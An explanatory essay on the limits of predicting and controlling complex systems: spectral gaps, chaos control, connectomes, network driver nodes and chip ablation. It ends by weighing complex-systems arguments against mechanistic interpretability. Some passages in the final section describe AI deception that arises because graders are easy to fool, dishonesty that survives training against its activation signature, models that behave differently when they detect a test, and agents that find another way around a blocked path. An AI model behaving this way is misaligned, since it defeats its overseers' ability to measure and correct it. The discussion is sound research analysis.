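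For every whole number n, they constructed interactions for which the lowest-energy state of the grid contains a record of a universal computer running on input n. The gap is at least 1 if the computer eventually stops, and there is no gap if it runs for ever. Any general method for finding the gap from the three tables would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

Testing small samples does not solve this problem. As the grid grows, it seems to have no gap until, at some size, a gap of 1 suddenly appears. No algorithm can calculate that size for every such system. Physicists often simulate increasingly large samples and extrapolate, but Cubitt and colleagues conclude that no such method can work in general.

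Undecidability in these theorems applies to an infinite family of cases, many of which may be easy. Physicists have proved that certain well-known models have a gap and that others do not. Cubitt and colleagues also proved that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether some individual systems have a gap, but their method cannot identify such a system. They called their models highly artificial and did not know whether the result would hold for more natural models, for one-dimensional chains or after small changes to the interactions. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to chains. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) examines whether the undecidable behaviour in chains is stable.

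The theorem also depends on letting the grid grow without limit. For any finite grid, a computer can in principle calculate the gap. Similarly, an automaton with 100 cells in a ring has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it must begin to repeat itself within about 10³⁰ steps. A computer that followed it that far could answer any question about its future, but no computer could complete that many steps by brute force. For a particular finite system, these theorems can at most suggest that its behaviour might not be derivable in practice, and even that would need separate evidence.

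### Coarse descriptions of irreducible systems

*Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. Each follows a chaotic path that nobody could forecast beyond a few collisions, but the thermostat works because it responds to the temperature, an average over all of them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for similar summaries of cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, chose a way to summarise each block as a single symbol, and searched for a simpler automaton that could run on the summaries. For every starting row, running the original automaton and then summarising the result had to give exactly the same answer as summarising the row first and then running the simpler automaton.

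Rule 146, a cellular automaton, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and wrote 1 for a group only if all three cells were 1. These summaries follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Each step of rule 128 corresponds to three steps of rule 146. Ten consecutive 1s in the summary lose one from each end at each step of rule 128, so they disappear after five steps. Anyone can forecast this without running rule 146, but the forecast leaves out all the finer detail.

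Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions of some kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether their search failed on the other 16 for a fundamental reason or because their computers were too slow to search further.

Rule 110 was among the successes, so a coarse description of an irreducible system can be predictable. But the prediction obtained for rule 110 is trivial. The sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row, because the rule never produces it. The coarse description of rule 146 is much more informative, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld also constructed an irreducible automaton with an informative coarse description, but they did it by running rule 110 alongside rule 128, which was already easy to predict, with no interaction between the two.

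Their result therefore refutes the argument that an irreducible system must be unpredictable at every level, but it does not guarantee that the predictable part of a system will include the behaviour someone cares about. Their search also began with a guess at a block size and a summary, and most of the work was finding a guess that passed.

### Controlling chaos

An operator may not need a long forecast to keep a system near a chosen behaviour. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, used this fact to control chaotic systems with very small adjustments. A chaotic system's range of motion typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are paths that would repeat for ever if the system were exactly on them. The operator picks an orbit that suits her purpose, waits for the system to come close to it, and then adjusts one parameter slightly at each step to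 keep it there.

The logistic map x → rx(1 − x) with r = 3.9 is chaotic and simple enough to control by hand. Its simplest unstable orbit is a fixed point, a value that the map leaves unchanged. Solving x = 3.9x(1 − x) gives x = 1 − 1/3.9 ≈ 0.7436. The map's slope there is 3.9 × (1 − 2 × 0.7436) ≈ −1.9, so a small deviation nearly doubles and switches sides at each step. A deviation of 0.005 grows to about 0.0096 after one step and about 0.13 after five.

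Suppose the operator can change r a little before each step. Raising r by δ raises the next value of x by about 0.7436 × 0.2564 × δ ≈ 0.19066δ. To cancel a deviation d, she needs −1.9d + 0.19066δ = 0, which gives δ ≈ 9.97d. If x is 0.005 too high, she raises r by 0.05 for one step, and the deviation shrinks to about 0.0002, not to zero, because the curve is not quite straight. She measures x again, changes r by about 0.002, and the next deviation is less than a millionth.

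If she can change r by no more than 0.05, this works only when x is within about 0.005 of the fixed point. She leaves r alone until x comes that close, which typically takes on the order of a hundred steps.

The operator doesn't need the formula for the map. She can plot each recorded value of x against the next one, find where the curve crosses the line on which the two values are equal, and measure the curve's slope there. If she repeats this at r = 3.91, the crossing moves from 0.7436 to 0.7442, and she can work out from that shift how strongly r acts. Her estimates can be rough, because any multiplier between about 4.7 and 15.2, in place of 9.97, will make small deviations shrink. Ott and colleagues designed their method for experimenters who have no equations and can record only one changing quantity.

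Forecasting the map 33 steps ahead requires about ten correct decimal places at the start, because errors grow uncorrected along the way. The operator forecasts only one step before measuring again, so her errors don't build up. A system that can't be predicted far ahead may therefore still be controllable. Her control also makes long-range prediction possible again, since she can confidently say that x will be close to 0.7436 a thousand steps from now.

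Ott and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a chaotic map with two variables, starting from 128 random states for each limit on the adjustments. Tighter limits meant a longer average wait before the system came under control, roughly as they had predicted. When they added random noise, the system stayed near its target most of the time but occasionally broke away, and the operator then had to wait for it to return. Later in 1990, experimenters controlled a laboratory system the same way without using equations for it, and switched it between two orbits at will.

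Ott and colleagues argued that chaos can be an advantage. A small adjustment to a system with a stable orbit changes that orbit only slightly, whereas an operator of a chaotic system can choose among many orbits. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used this sensitivity to shorten the wait, since a tiny early push can send a chaotic system quickly towards the target. In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the method to systems with more variables.

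Liu and Barabási observe more generally that researchers can solve many fundamental control problems without knowing every detail of a system's equations. This weakens the connection they draw between controlling a system and our ultimate understanding of it.

With small adjustments, the operator can hold the system only on orbits that it already has. To keep the logistic map at 0.6, she would need to make a large change, lowering r to 2.5, where 0.6 is a stable fixed point and needs no further correction. A large change can also remove the chaos from Lorenz's model, where the circulation settles down if the heating is weak enough that 10 replaces 28 in the second equation. Corrections must also be fast, because they are useless if they arrive after the system has moved on. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, partly solved this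 problem by calculating each correction one or more cycles in advance, which brings back some need for prediction.

Attempts to control the weather show that these successes do not generalize to every system. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the mathematician John von Neumann and the engineer Vladimir Zworykin proposed in the 1940s to predict the weather by computer and then control it. They wrote that "only with exact scientific weather knowledge will effective weather control be possible." Forecasts for the next few days became good, but control did not follow. In 1947 an American project dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice on a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. The storm turned 130 degrees and struck Georgia. One storm is not enough to show that the dry ice caused the turn. A second project, which began in 1962 and lasted for decades, never succeeded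 either.

Chaos is only part of the reason. Another part is that nobody has a control that moves a hurricane by a small, known amount, as changing r moves x. A scientist The Transmitter consulted makes a similar point about nervous systems. Applying a magnetic field aligns the atoms of an ordinary magnet. Even in simple models of neural networks, the equivalent of that field is a complicated combination of inputs that excites some cells and inhibits others, and experimenters lack the tools to apply it to a brain.

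## Complete maps of worms, networks and a chip, 1986 to 2026

In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of the complete nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. They made it by tracing the worm's nerve cells through electron-microscope images. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. According to *From small brains to smart machines*, they form about 7,000 synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. Some synapses are chemical, and others, called gap junctions, pass electric current directly.

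The first map contained mistakes. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), Varshney, Chen and colleagues judged the published wiring diagrams inaccurate and incomplete, and assembled a consistent version from White's materials and new images. But even a perfect diagram of this kind would leave out much of how a neuron affects its neighbours.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

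A synapse on the map may excite or inhibit the receiving neuron, strongly or weakly, quickly or slowly, and its appearance often does not show which. A neuron's genes are only a partial guide to its effect. The worm neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but in experiments AFD excites AIY. Some synapses do nothing at a given moment. In the crab's stomach, chemicals called neuromodulators switch on some of the circuits that the wiring allows and leave others idle. Neurons also release signalling molecules, such as small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they have no synapse with.

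Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, measured how much these omissions matter. They bred worms whose neurons fire when light hits them and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, shone light on one neuron in its head every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,427 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those in the head. They then simulated the same experiment, taking the strength of each connection from the map and its sign from gene expression.

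The map was some help. Neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, and pairs that the simulation linked strongly tended to show larger responses. But the simulation predicted the size of each response less accurately than guessing the average for every pair would have. Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding any connections. The match improved but was still poor.

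Connections missing from the map were part of the reason. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted almost no response to it in three other types of neuron, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the responses shrank or vanished. Across the head, 1,314 pairs of neurons passed a strict test for a reliable response, and in at least 53 of these the signal disappeared completely in the mutants. The true number may be higher, because this count leaves out pairs that communicate through both synapses and neuropeptides. The wiring also predicted responses somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms, as expected if the mutants had lost signals that the map never showed, but the match was still poor.

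The measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did. This is partly because the atlas records what the network does with a signal, so nobody has to derive it from the connections. When RID fires and another neuron lights up, the signal may have travelled by any number of routes. The atlas is limited because the worms could not move and responses varied from one trial to the next. It also contains little about how signals combine, because nobody stimulated two neurons at once. The worm's small size may also make drifting chemicals unusually important.

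### From wiring to working models

Modellers have made progress by combining the wiring map with other data. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024) describes a simulated worm that crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag. The modellers took the connections between neurons from the map, but fitted the strengths of those connections to recordings of neural activity.

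In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of a much larger brain, that of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated nearly all of it, using the same simple electrical rule for every neuron. They used estimates of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. When they switched on the simulated sugar sensors, the model correctly identified neurons that real flies need to begin feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, fixed the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways and trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion. Its neurons then behaved as 26 earlier studies had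 reported.

These results are better than one would expect from the worm atlas. They concern particular pathways with known functions, such as tasting sugar or detecting motion, and knowing the function helps researchers choose the simulation's inputs or fill in the missing numbers. Neither model covers a hungry, frightened or courting fly, whose neuromodulators would change how the same wiring works.

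### Driver nodes

Network scientists hoped to avoid the problem of missing link strengths. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási asked how many components of a network someone must act on directly to steer all of them, knowing only which components are linked. They called these components driver nodes. They could usually ignore the exact strengths because, by a theorem from the 1970s, a linear network that passes Kalman's rank test for one choice of strengths passes it for almost every other choice.

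Testing every possible set of driver nodes would take far too long, but Liu and colleagues proved that the smallest number needed can be found quickly using a maximum matching. This is the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each node that no link in the set points to needs its own input.

In a chain of four nodes, all three links qualify, so only the first node needs an input. In a star, where one hub points to three other nodes, only one link can be chosen because all three start at the hub. The hub and two of the outer nodes then need separate inputs. As with two identical rooms on one valve, an operator can use the hub to set any one outer node but not all of them together (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2012, *Control centrality and hierarchical structure in complex networks*).

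Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. A few of their results are below.

| Network | Nodes | Share of nodes needing their own input |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Web pages of one university | 325,729 | 67.7% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Neurons of *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

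The worm would need 49 inputs and the company only one. Liu and colleagues had expected roughly the reverse, with few drivers in gene networks, whose purpose is control, and many in social networks, where people resist it. Driver nodes tended not to be the best-connected ones. When the researchers shuffled the links at random but kept the number entering and leaving each node the same, the number of drivers barely changed. Counting the links at each node seemed to be enough to tell whether a system was easy to steer.

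### One input on paper

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011), Cowan, Chastain and colleagues accepted the mathematics of the earlier 2011 calculation but rejected its assumption that a node receiving no signal keeps its value for ever unless the map links the node to itself. Most of the maps had no such links. Real components rarely behave like this. An unstimulated neuron returns to its resting state, proteins break down, and animals die even without predators.

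Adding this decay to the equations has the same effect as giving every node a link to itself. All those self-links together form a maximum matching, because each starts and ends at a different node. Every node then has a chosen link pointing to it, and the whole network needs one input. The result holds for the yeast genes, the power grid and the worm alike, whatever their wiring. (The one signal may have to enter at several nodes, so that it can reach all the others.)

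Cowan and colleagues thought it neither reasonable nor practical to conclude that a single signal could steer a cell, and took that conclusion as evidence that the test was the wrong tool. They allowed that the original assumption might be fair when control acts much faster than the nodes decay on their own. But the test's answer for yeast drops from more than 4,000 inputs to one when the modeller includes a term that most real systems have, so it reveals little about yeast. They thought a better question was whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable.

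The two rooms on one valve show what "almost" means. Suppose the second room loses heat 0.1% faster than the first. If x and y are the two temperatures above the outdoor temperature and u is the heating, then

- dx/dt = −x + u
- dy/dt = −1.001y + u

The system passes Kalman's test, because B = (1, 1) and AB = (−1, −1.001) point in slightly different directions. Suppose the rooms start at the same temperature and the householder wants the first to be one degree warmer than the second. Subtracting the equations shows that the difference d = x − y obeys dd/dt = −d + 0.001y, so d can't reach 1 unless y rises above 1,000. The householder must therefore heat both rooms to more than 1,000 degrees and then cool them again. Even then the difference soon fades. Kalman's test shows only whether a state can be reached, not whether the system can be kept there.

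### Long detours

This is a general problem for large networks with few inputs. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, studied a favorable case, with linear equations, exactly known strengths and no noise. In this case, a standard formula gives the input that moves the system to its target with the least energy, where energy means the square of the input added up over time. They calculated this input for random networks and checked whether it brought the system to within a millionth of the target.

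One driver node was enough in theory to control every network, but the calculation almost always failed until about a fifth of the nodes had their own inputs. As that share rose further, the calculation soon succeeded almost every time. The shift from failure to success was more abrupt in larger networks. Choosing the best-connected or worst-connected nodes as drivers, rather than random ones, made hardly any difference.

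The paths were also surprisingly long, typically about 100,000 units to reach a target 0.01 away when 15 of 100 nodes were driven. A car shows why even a small change may require a detour. Someone driving forward at 50 kilometres an hour who wants to be a metre further back, at the same speed, has to stop, reverse past the point and accelerate again, because the driver controls the car's position only through its speed. Similarly, a node without its own input moves only as its neighbours push it. If they are pushing it up and the target is lower, the operator must first change the neighbours until the push reverses, and most of them may not have inputs either.

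More precise arithmetic does not help much, because the required precision grows exponentially as the number of inputs falls, much as it does when forecasting a chaotic system further ahead. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues found the same limit in terms of energy in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*. If every node has an input, the maximum energy needed grows more slowly than the network, but if only one node has an input, some changes of state need a prohibitive amount.

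Detours are a further problem in nonlinear systems, such as brains and power grids. Engineers usually treat such a system as linear close to its present state. A path that goes 100,000 units away soon leaves the region where that approximation works, so a plan based on the approximation will fail even if the arithmetic is perfect.

These results concern full controllability. *Controlling complex networks with complex nodes* (D'Souza, di Bernardo and Liu, 2023) notes that it may be enough to keep a system away from collapse or to guide it to any of several acceptable states. In a method called pinning control, acting on a fairly small share of the nodes is enough to draw the whole network towards a common behaviour. This is closer to what the keeper of a trout lake wants, since she has no interest in setting the number of every species separately.

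### Predicting which worm neurons matter

The wiring did prove useful for the narrower question of which neurons a worm needs to move normally. A worm crawls away when touched gently. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) treated the touch sensors as inputs and the 95 body muscles as outputs, and calculated how many muscles the inputs could move independently. In an intact worm the answer was 89. They then removed each class of neuron from the map in turn and repeated the calculation.

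The worm's wiring is so dense that signals can still reach every muscle after the loss of any one class of neurons, so tracing the connections alone would not have shown which classes matter for control. Removing a single class changed the number of controllable muscles for only nine of the classes. The researchers found three more by testing which classes were needed to control the motor neurons. Earlier experiments had linked all of these twelve to movement except a neuron called PDB. Five motor neurons, including PDB, carry independent signals to a group of seven muscles near the tail, so five of those muscles can move independently. Without PDB, only four can.

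The researchers tested the prediction by ablation (destroying or switching off a component to see what changes), a method also used on parts of language models. They killed PDB with a laser in 43 worms and put 35 others through the same procedure without killing it. Worms normally make their sharpest turns towards the belly. The worms that still had PDB did so in 81.9% of sharp turns, and those without it in 63.8%.

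A second prediction was less likely to be right by chance. The six DD motor neurons look much alike on the map, but the calculation implied that losing any one of DD04, DD05 or DD06 would impair movement, while losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 would not. The researchers tested four of the six. Killing DD04 or DD05 changed how the worm moved its tail, and killing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect.

Some of the evidence is thin. Only 18 worms lost DD04, and several of the differences in posture after worms lost PDB were barely statistically significant. The theory predicted that losing PDB would affect movement, but not that it would affect the direction of turns. Still, Yan and colleagues had stated in advance which ablations would matter and which would not, and all five that they tested had the predicted result.

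This worked despite Cowan and colleagues' criticism. The calculation assumes that two muscles fed by one neuron always move in step, which is exactly true only if they relax at the same rate. If their rates differ slightly, one signal can in theory separate them, as one valve can separate the two rooms. But a worm can't make the equivalent of a thousand-degree detour, so the cruder calculation may come closer to what its muscles can do. The calculation also identifies only the parts the worm needs for control it already has, and nobody used the map to steer a worm.

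*Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* extends the calculation to all 38,781 pairs and 3,580,779 triplets of the worm's 279 neurons outside the throat. A computer can work through them all, but a laboratory could test only a tiny fraction.

### Neuroscience on a microchip

Ablation is harder to interpret when no theory predicts the result. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried ablation and several other methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that people already understood completely. It dates from 1975, has 3,510 transistors and was used in early home computers and game consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and built a simulation from its wiring. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulated chip and treated each game as a behaviour.

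"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017) describes disabling each transistor in a simulated chip, one at a time, to see whether three video games would still run. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 was needed for only one or two games. Some were essential only to *Donkey Kong*, so a careless investigator might have concluded that their function was to run that game.

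No transistor in the chip is dedicated to a single game. Each one is part of a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding two binary digits, and the games are stored in memory outside the chip. A transistor can be essential to only one of the three games because that game uses an operation the other two do not. It might also have been essential to a fourth game, had one been tested. The ablation result is accurate, but it depends on which games were tested, and naming the transistor after one game makes it sound like a fact about the transistor alone.

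Other methods also found patterns that meant little. Some transistors switched more often when the latest point on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct part in producing the picture. Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors gave rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they have no function in the chip. Sorting the transistors by their connections produced groups without explaining what any group was for. Reducing all the activity to a few shared patterns worked better, since some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading from memory and writing to it. Even so, Jonas and Kording concluded that none of the methods had shown how the chip processes information.

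Methods that fail on the chip might still work on a brain, because the two differ. Jonas and Kording accepted that neurons are slower and more complicated than transistors, have far more inputs, and work in parallel on a much greater scale, and that brains evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip. But researchers would have to show that the methods work on a brain, and they have no blueprint of one to check their answers against.

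The choice of behaviours is also open to criticism. A game uses almost every part of the processor thousands of times a second, so losing one part usually either has no visible effect or stops the game. A good experimenter would give an animal simpler tasks that differ in only one way. Short programs that only added numbers, or only compared them, would probably have made the adding circuit much easier to find. The study is stronger evidence against naming a component after whatever fails without it than against ablation itself.

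Wiring also reveals more about the chip than about the worm. A transistor follows a simple rule, and the simulation ran all three games using only that rule and the connections. White's map lacks the corresponding rules for neurons. The games' programmers needed neither the rule nor the wiring, because they controlled the chip with the 56 instructions listed in its manual.

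## The complex-systems argument about neural networks, 2022 to 2026

A trained neural network comes with nothing like the 6502 chip's manual. Mechanistic interpretability tries to make up for this by studying the network's components. Since 2022, several AI safety researchers have argued that the attempt will probably fail, for much the same reasons that governments struggle to control economies and wardens struggle to control ecosystems. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

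1. A large neural network has very many interacting components, with feedback and redundancy (several components that do the same job).
2. Systems of this kind resist or distort attempts to control them.
3. Knowing the components one at a time does not show how the whole will respond.
4. Therefore, knowing the components will not be enough to control a neural network.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 blog post, uses computational irreducibility to defend the third premise. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott defend it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) by pointing to the size of the networks. They think any explanation short enough for a person to understand will leave out the rare cases where much of the danger lies.

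The broadest premise is that complex systems resist control. If they always did, every method of control would fail, including representation engineering, the method Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Representation engineering means reading and changing broad patterns of activity across many neurons.

### Policy resistance

The idea that complex systems resist control comes largely from the study of companies, cities and economies. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, by the engineer Jay Forrester (1971), describes a computer model of a city that he developed after long talks with a former mayor of Boston. He used it to test four common programmes for poor districts: jobs, worker training, federal money and cheap housing. In the model, the programmes ranged from ineffective to seriously harmful.

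Forrester attributed this to migration. Suppose people judge a city by the sum of its homes and jobs per 100 households, and keep moving in until that sum falls to 190, the level they could get elsewhere. A city with 100,000 homes and 90,000 jobs then settles at 100,000 households. If the government builds 10,000 more homes, people move in until there are about 105,000 households. The sum is 190 again, but there are now about 85.5 jobs per 100 households instead of 90. If the new homes also take land from businesses that employed 10,000 people, the city stays at 100,000 households, with 80 jobs per 100 households.

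This response, in which the people affected by an intervention cancel its effect, is now called policy resistance. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas identified a related problem for forecasters, now called the Lucas critique. Suppose unemployment is 5% minus the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. While everyone expects 2% inflation, years with 3% inflation have 4% unemployment. A government that finds this pattern in its records might hold inflation at 5%, hoping for 2% unemployment. This works until people expect 5% inflation, and then unemployment returns to 5%. The recorded pattern was real, but it depended on expectations that the policy changed.

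Forrester found that people in troubled companies usually described their own work and their reasons for it accurately, but misjudged the combined effect of their sensible decisions. He thought the information they had was generally sufficient for a computer to derive the company's behaviour. His results for cities were also derived from a model rather than measured in real cities, and he accepted that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it.

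### When the components adapt

A neural network's components do respond to intervention during training, because training adjusts each weight according to its effect on an output that all the other weights help to produce. If the people who grade a model's answers are easy to fool, training may produce a model that fools them. Stricter graders introduced later may then teach it to deceive more skilfully. Lucas's problem can also arise. If researchers find a pattern of activations that accompanies dishonest answers, and developers train the model to avoid it, training could remove the pattern but leave the dishonesty.

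Policy resistance is also likely once people use the model, and the components that adapt are then mostly people. Some users will look for wordings that get round a new restriction. If a popular writing assistant favours one style, that style will become more common in the text that later models learn from.

A neural network is much less able to resist in this way while its weights stay fixed. A neuron whose neighbour has changed still applies the same rule to its new inputs. Other components may make up for one that a researcher switches off, and Hendrycks and Hiscott note in AI Frontiers that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. But this compensation follows from fixed weights, so it doesn't change over time and researchers can measure it. A doctor who gives too little of an antibiotic has a harder problem, because the surviving bacteria may evolve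 resistance.

However, fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour in a long task. Each token a language model produces becomes part of its next input, and the results of any program it runs may too. If an operator blocks one way of completing the task, the model may read the error message and try another. The operator then has to predict the behaviour of a feedback loop that includes the model and its surroundings, as Forrester had to with companies.

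### Does complexity prevent control?

Critics of the complex-systems argument have called it partly circular. If people call a system complex because they find it hard to understand and control, then the claim that complex systems are hard to control follows from the definition. Defenders can avoid this by defining complexity through features they can check without trying to control the system. For example, they might require a complex system to have many components, no central controller, exchanges with the outside world, and feedback through which earlier interactions affect later ones. A neural network in training has all of these features.

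With that definition, the premise becomes an empirical claim, and it has exceptions. A thermostat keeps the air in an office warm, and an operator can hold a chaotic map near a fixed point. Training reliably lowers a neural network's measured error, even though billions of weights affect one another. In each case, someone can measure the quantity they want to control and move it in a known direction. A developer who wants a model to be honest in every conversation has no comparable way to measure honesty, and that may be a greater obstacle than the number of components.

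Another objection is that the usual examples end with the first failed attempt, such as a city building a motorway that fills with new drivers or a park introducing a predator that eats the wrong prey. But a central bank that helps create an asset bubble by lowering interest rates can raise them again. Feedback control works through such corrections, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that control is impossible.

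Forrester's work gives a reason not to rely on repeated correction alone. When a remedy slowly makes a problem worse, people may not see the connection and may apply more of it. In his model, cheap housing deepened poverty, which increased the pressure for more cheap housing. Repeated correction works only if the first failure is reversible and the operator can tell soon enough whether the last correction helped.

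Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than cities because researchers can copy them. Researchers can change one copy, leave another alone, and give both the same 10,000 requests, using the same random numbers to pick tokens. If the rest of the set-up is identical, every difference in the answers comes from the change. Forrester wanted governments to test laws on simulations before passing them, but a simulation only approximates a city, whereas researchers can test changes on an exact copy of a network.

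In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) name complexity, not opacity, as the main obstacle to a theory, because researchers can inspect training too. Researchers know the network's design, the data, the task and the rule for updating the weights, and they can record every weight at every step.

Developers can test copies of a network, but they choose the test requests, and the public will send others. Similarly, a mayor who could rerun last year as often as she liked would learn a lot about that year but would still have to guess about the next.

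### Irreducible networks

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that very capable future AI systems acting in their environments will plausibly be computationally irreducible. If so, no amount of study would reveal what such a system will do in a given environment faster than running it there. The post bases its argument mainly on a comparison with ecosystems, whose future is hard to compute because species interact in so many ways and keep creating new niches.

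The comparison supports a claim about the network's environment better than one about the network itself. Nobody has proved that a language model is irreducible. Even if one is, a developer can run it on any request she knows about. Her problem is the requests and events she cannot foresee.

The post also cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, as a warning, and attributes its failure to irreducibility. But the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, whom the post quotes, called the goal "radically premature", which doesn't imply that the brain is irreducible. Even the worm's wiring diagram lacks the strengths and signs of the connections, whereas researchers can read both in an artificial network. According to the post, this easier access will probably speed up the work only moderately.

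The argument leaves room for coarse models, which can make reliable predictions of limited scope, and therefore favours simple safety plans such as limiting the actions available to an AI system. A reader replied in the comments that detailed study of a network might be the way to find those coarse predictions. Someone who roughly knows how AlphaZero, a game-playing program, works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can forecast its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently depending on the answer. They would then know not to trust its test results, even if they could not predict what it would write. The reader admitted that this picture was unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility does not rule it out, and such a finding would matter more to a developer than most detailed forecasts.

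### Short explanations and rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott object in AI Frontiers that if a paragraph could capture everything an advanced model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. An advanced model's weights fill a file measured in terabytes, about a billion times the size of a paragraph. This objection does not depend on irreducibility. They accept that researchers can shorten the description a great deal by picking out the main features. But much of the model's size is there to handle cases that follow no simple rule, so a short description will tend to leave those cases out.

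They support this with several disappointing results. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a convincing pattern. When they used a different set of sentences, the pattern vanished. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so they were probably only part of the mechanism. In both cases, a short description fitted the examples it came from but worked less well on others.

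A description that correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.99% of requests will still be wrong 10,000 times a day if the model receives 100 million requests a day. If dangerous behaviour is concentrated in those failures, the description could be useless for preventing harm.

But a short statement can cover even rare cases if it leaves out detail. For example, "No account is overdrawn" can be true of every account in a large bank. The 4/3 limit on the gain from closing roads is a guarantee of this kind, and a developer would like a similar guarantee that a model will never reveal a password. She cannot test every input, so she would need a proof based on the model's mechanisms. This is a reason to study the mechanisms, although such a proof may not be feasible.

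An explanation does not have to fit into one person's memory. Programmers maintain software that nobody has read in full. They look up the part they need, which works when they can understand that part without understanding the rest.

The point about rare cases also applies to representation engineering. A direction that represents honesty reduces thousands of activations to one number, so it simplifies the model at least as much as a description of a few components does. It may be easier to use, because an engineer can adjust the number and observe the effect without first explaining the model. But she still has to check whether the direction represents honesty in unusual conversations too.

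### From transistors to programs

Understanding every level below a neural network is not enough to understand the network. A person can understand how a transistor works, how transistors make a processor, how to program the processor and how to train a neural network on it, and still have no idea how the trained network recognises a cat.

Computers also show that some properties do carry over from parts to wholes. In a typical 5-volt chip, a logic gate treats anything below 1.5 volts as 0 and anything above 3.5 volts as 1, and it outputs close to 0 or 5 volts. If a signal meant to be 0 arrives at 0.4 volts, the gate still treats it as 0 and sends out a clean signal, so small errors disappear at each gate. In a chain of 100 amplifiers, each 1% too strong, the errors would multiply and make the final signal 2.7 times as large as it should be. Because every gate works properly whenever its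 inputs are in the permitted range, an engineer can combine gates into an adder, and adders into a processor, without reconsidering the voltages each time.

Correct gates can in this way guarantee that a processor does arithmetic correctly, but they cannot guarantee that a program is harmless. An inspector who checked every gate in a computer used for bank fraud would find them all working perfectly. A plan to hire ten thousand researchers and assign each one a single circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, has the same problem. Every report could be accurate, and the circuits could still together do something that none of the reports describes.

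The reports would be easier to combine if each one stated which inputs its circuit can handle and what it outputs. Chip designers can state this because they set the voltage ranges before building the chip. Training doesn't set such ranges, so one circuit may depend on accidental details of another. Researchers have to find out whether usable boundaries formed anyway.

### Working upward or measuring from above

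Researchers who study circuits are betting that a neural network can be understood in parts. Simon and colleagues list the assumptions behind this work: features correspond to directions, features and circuits are located in particular components, each one matters for only a small share of inputs, and complicated computations are built from simpler ones. If all this is true, a network comes close to what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, and researchers can study a circuit on its own before asking how it affects others. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead describe a network as countless weak connections among huge numbers of components. Both descriptions could be right about different behaviours in the same model, so experiments would help settle the dispute more than analogies would.

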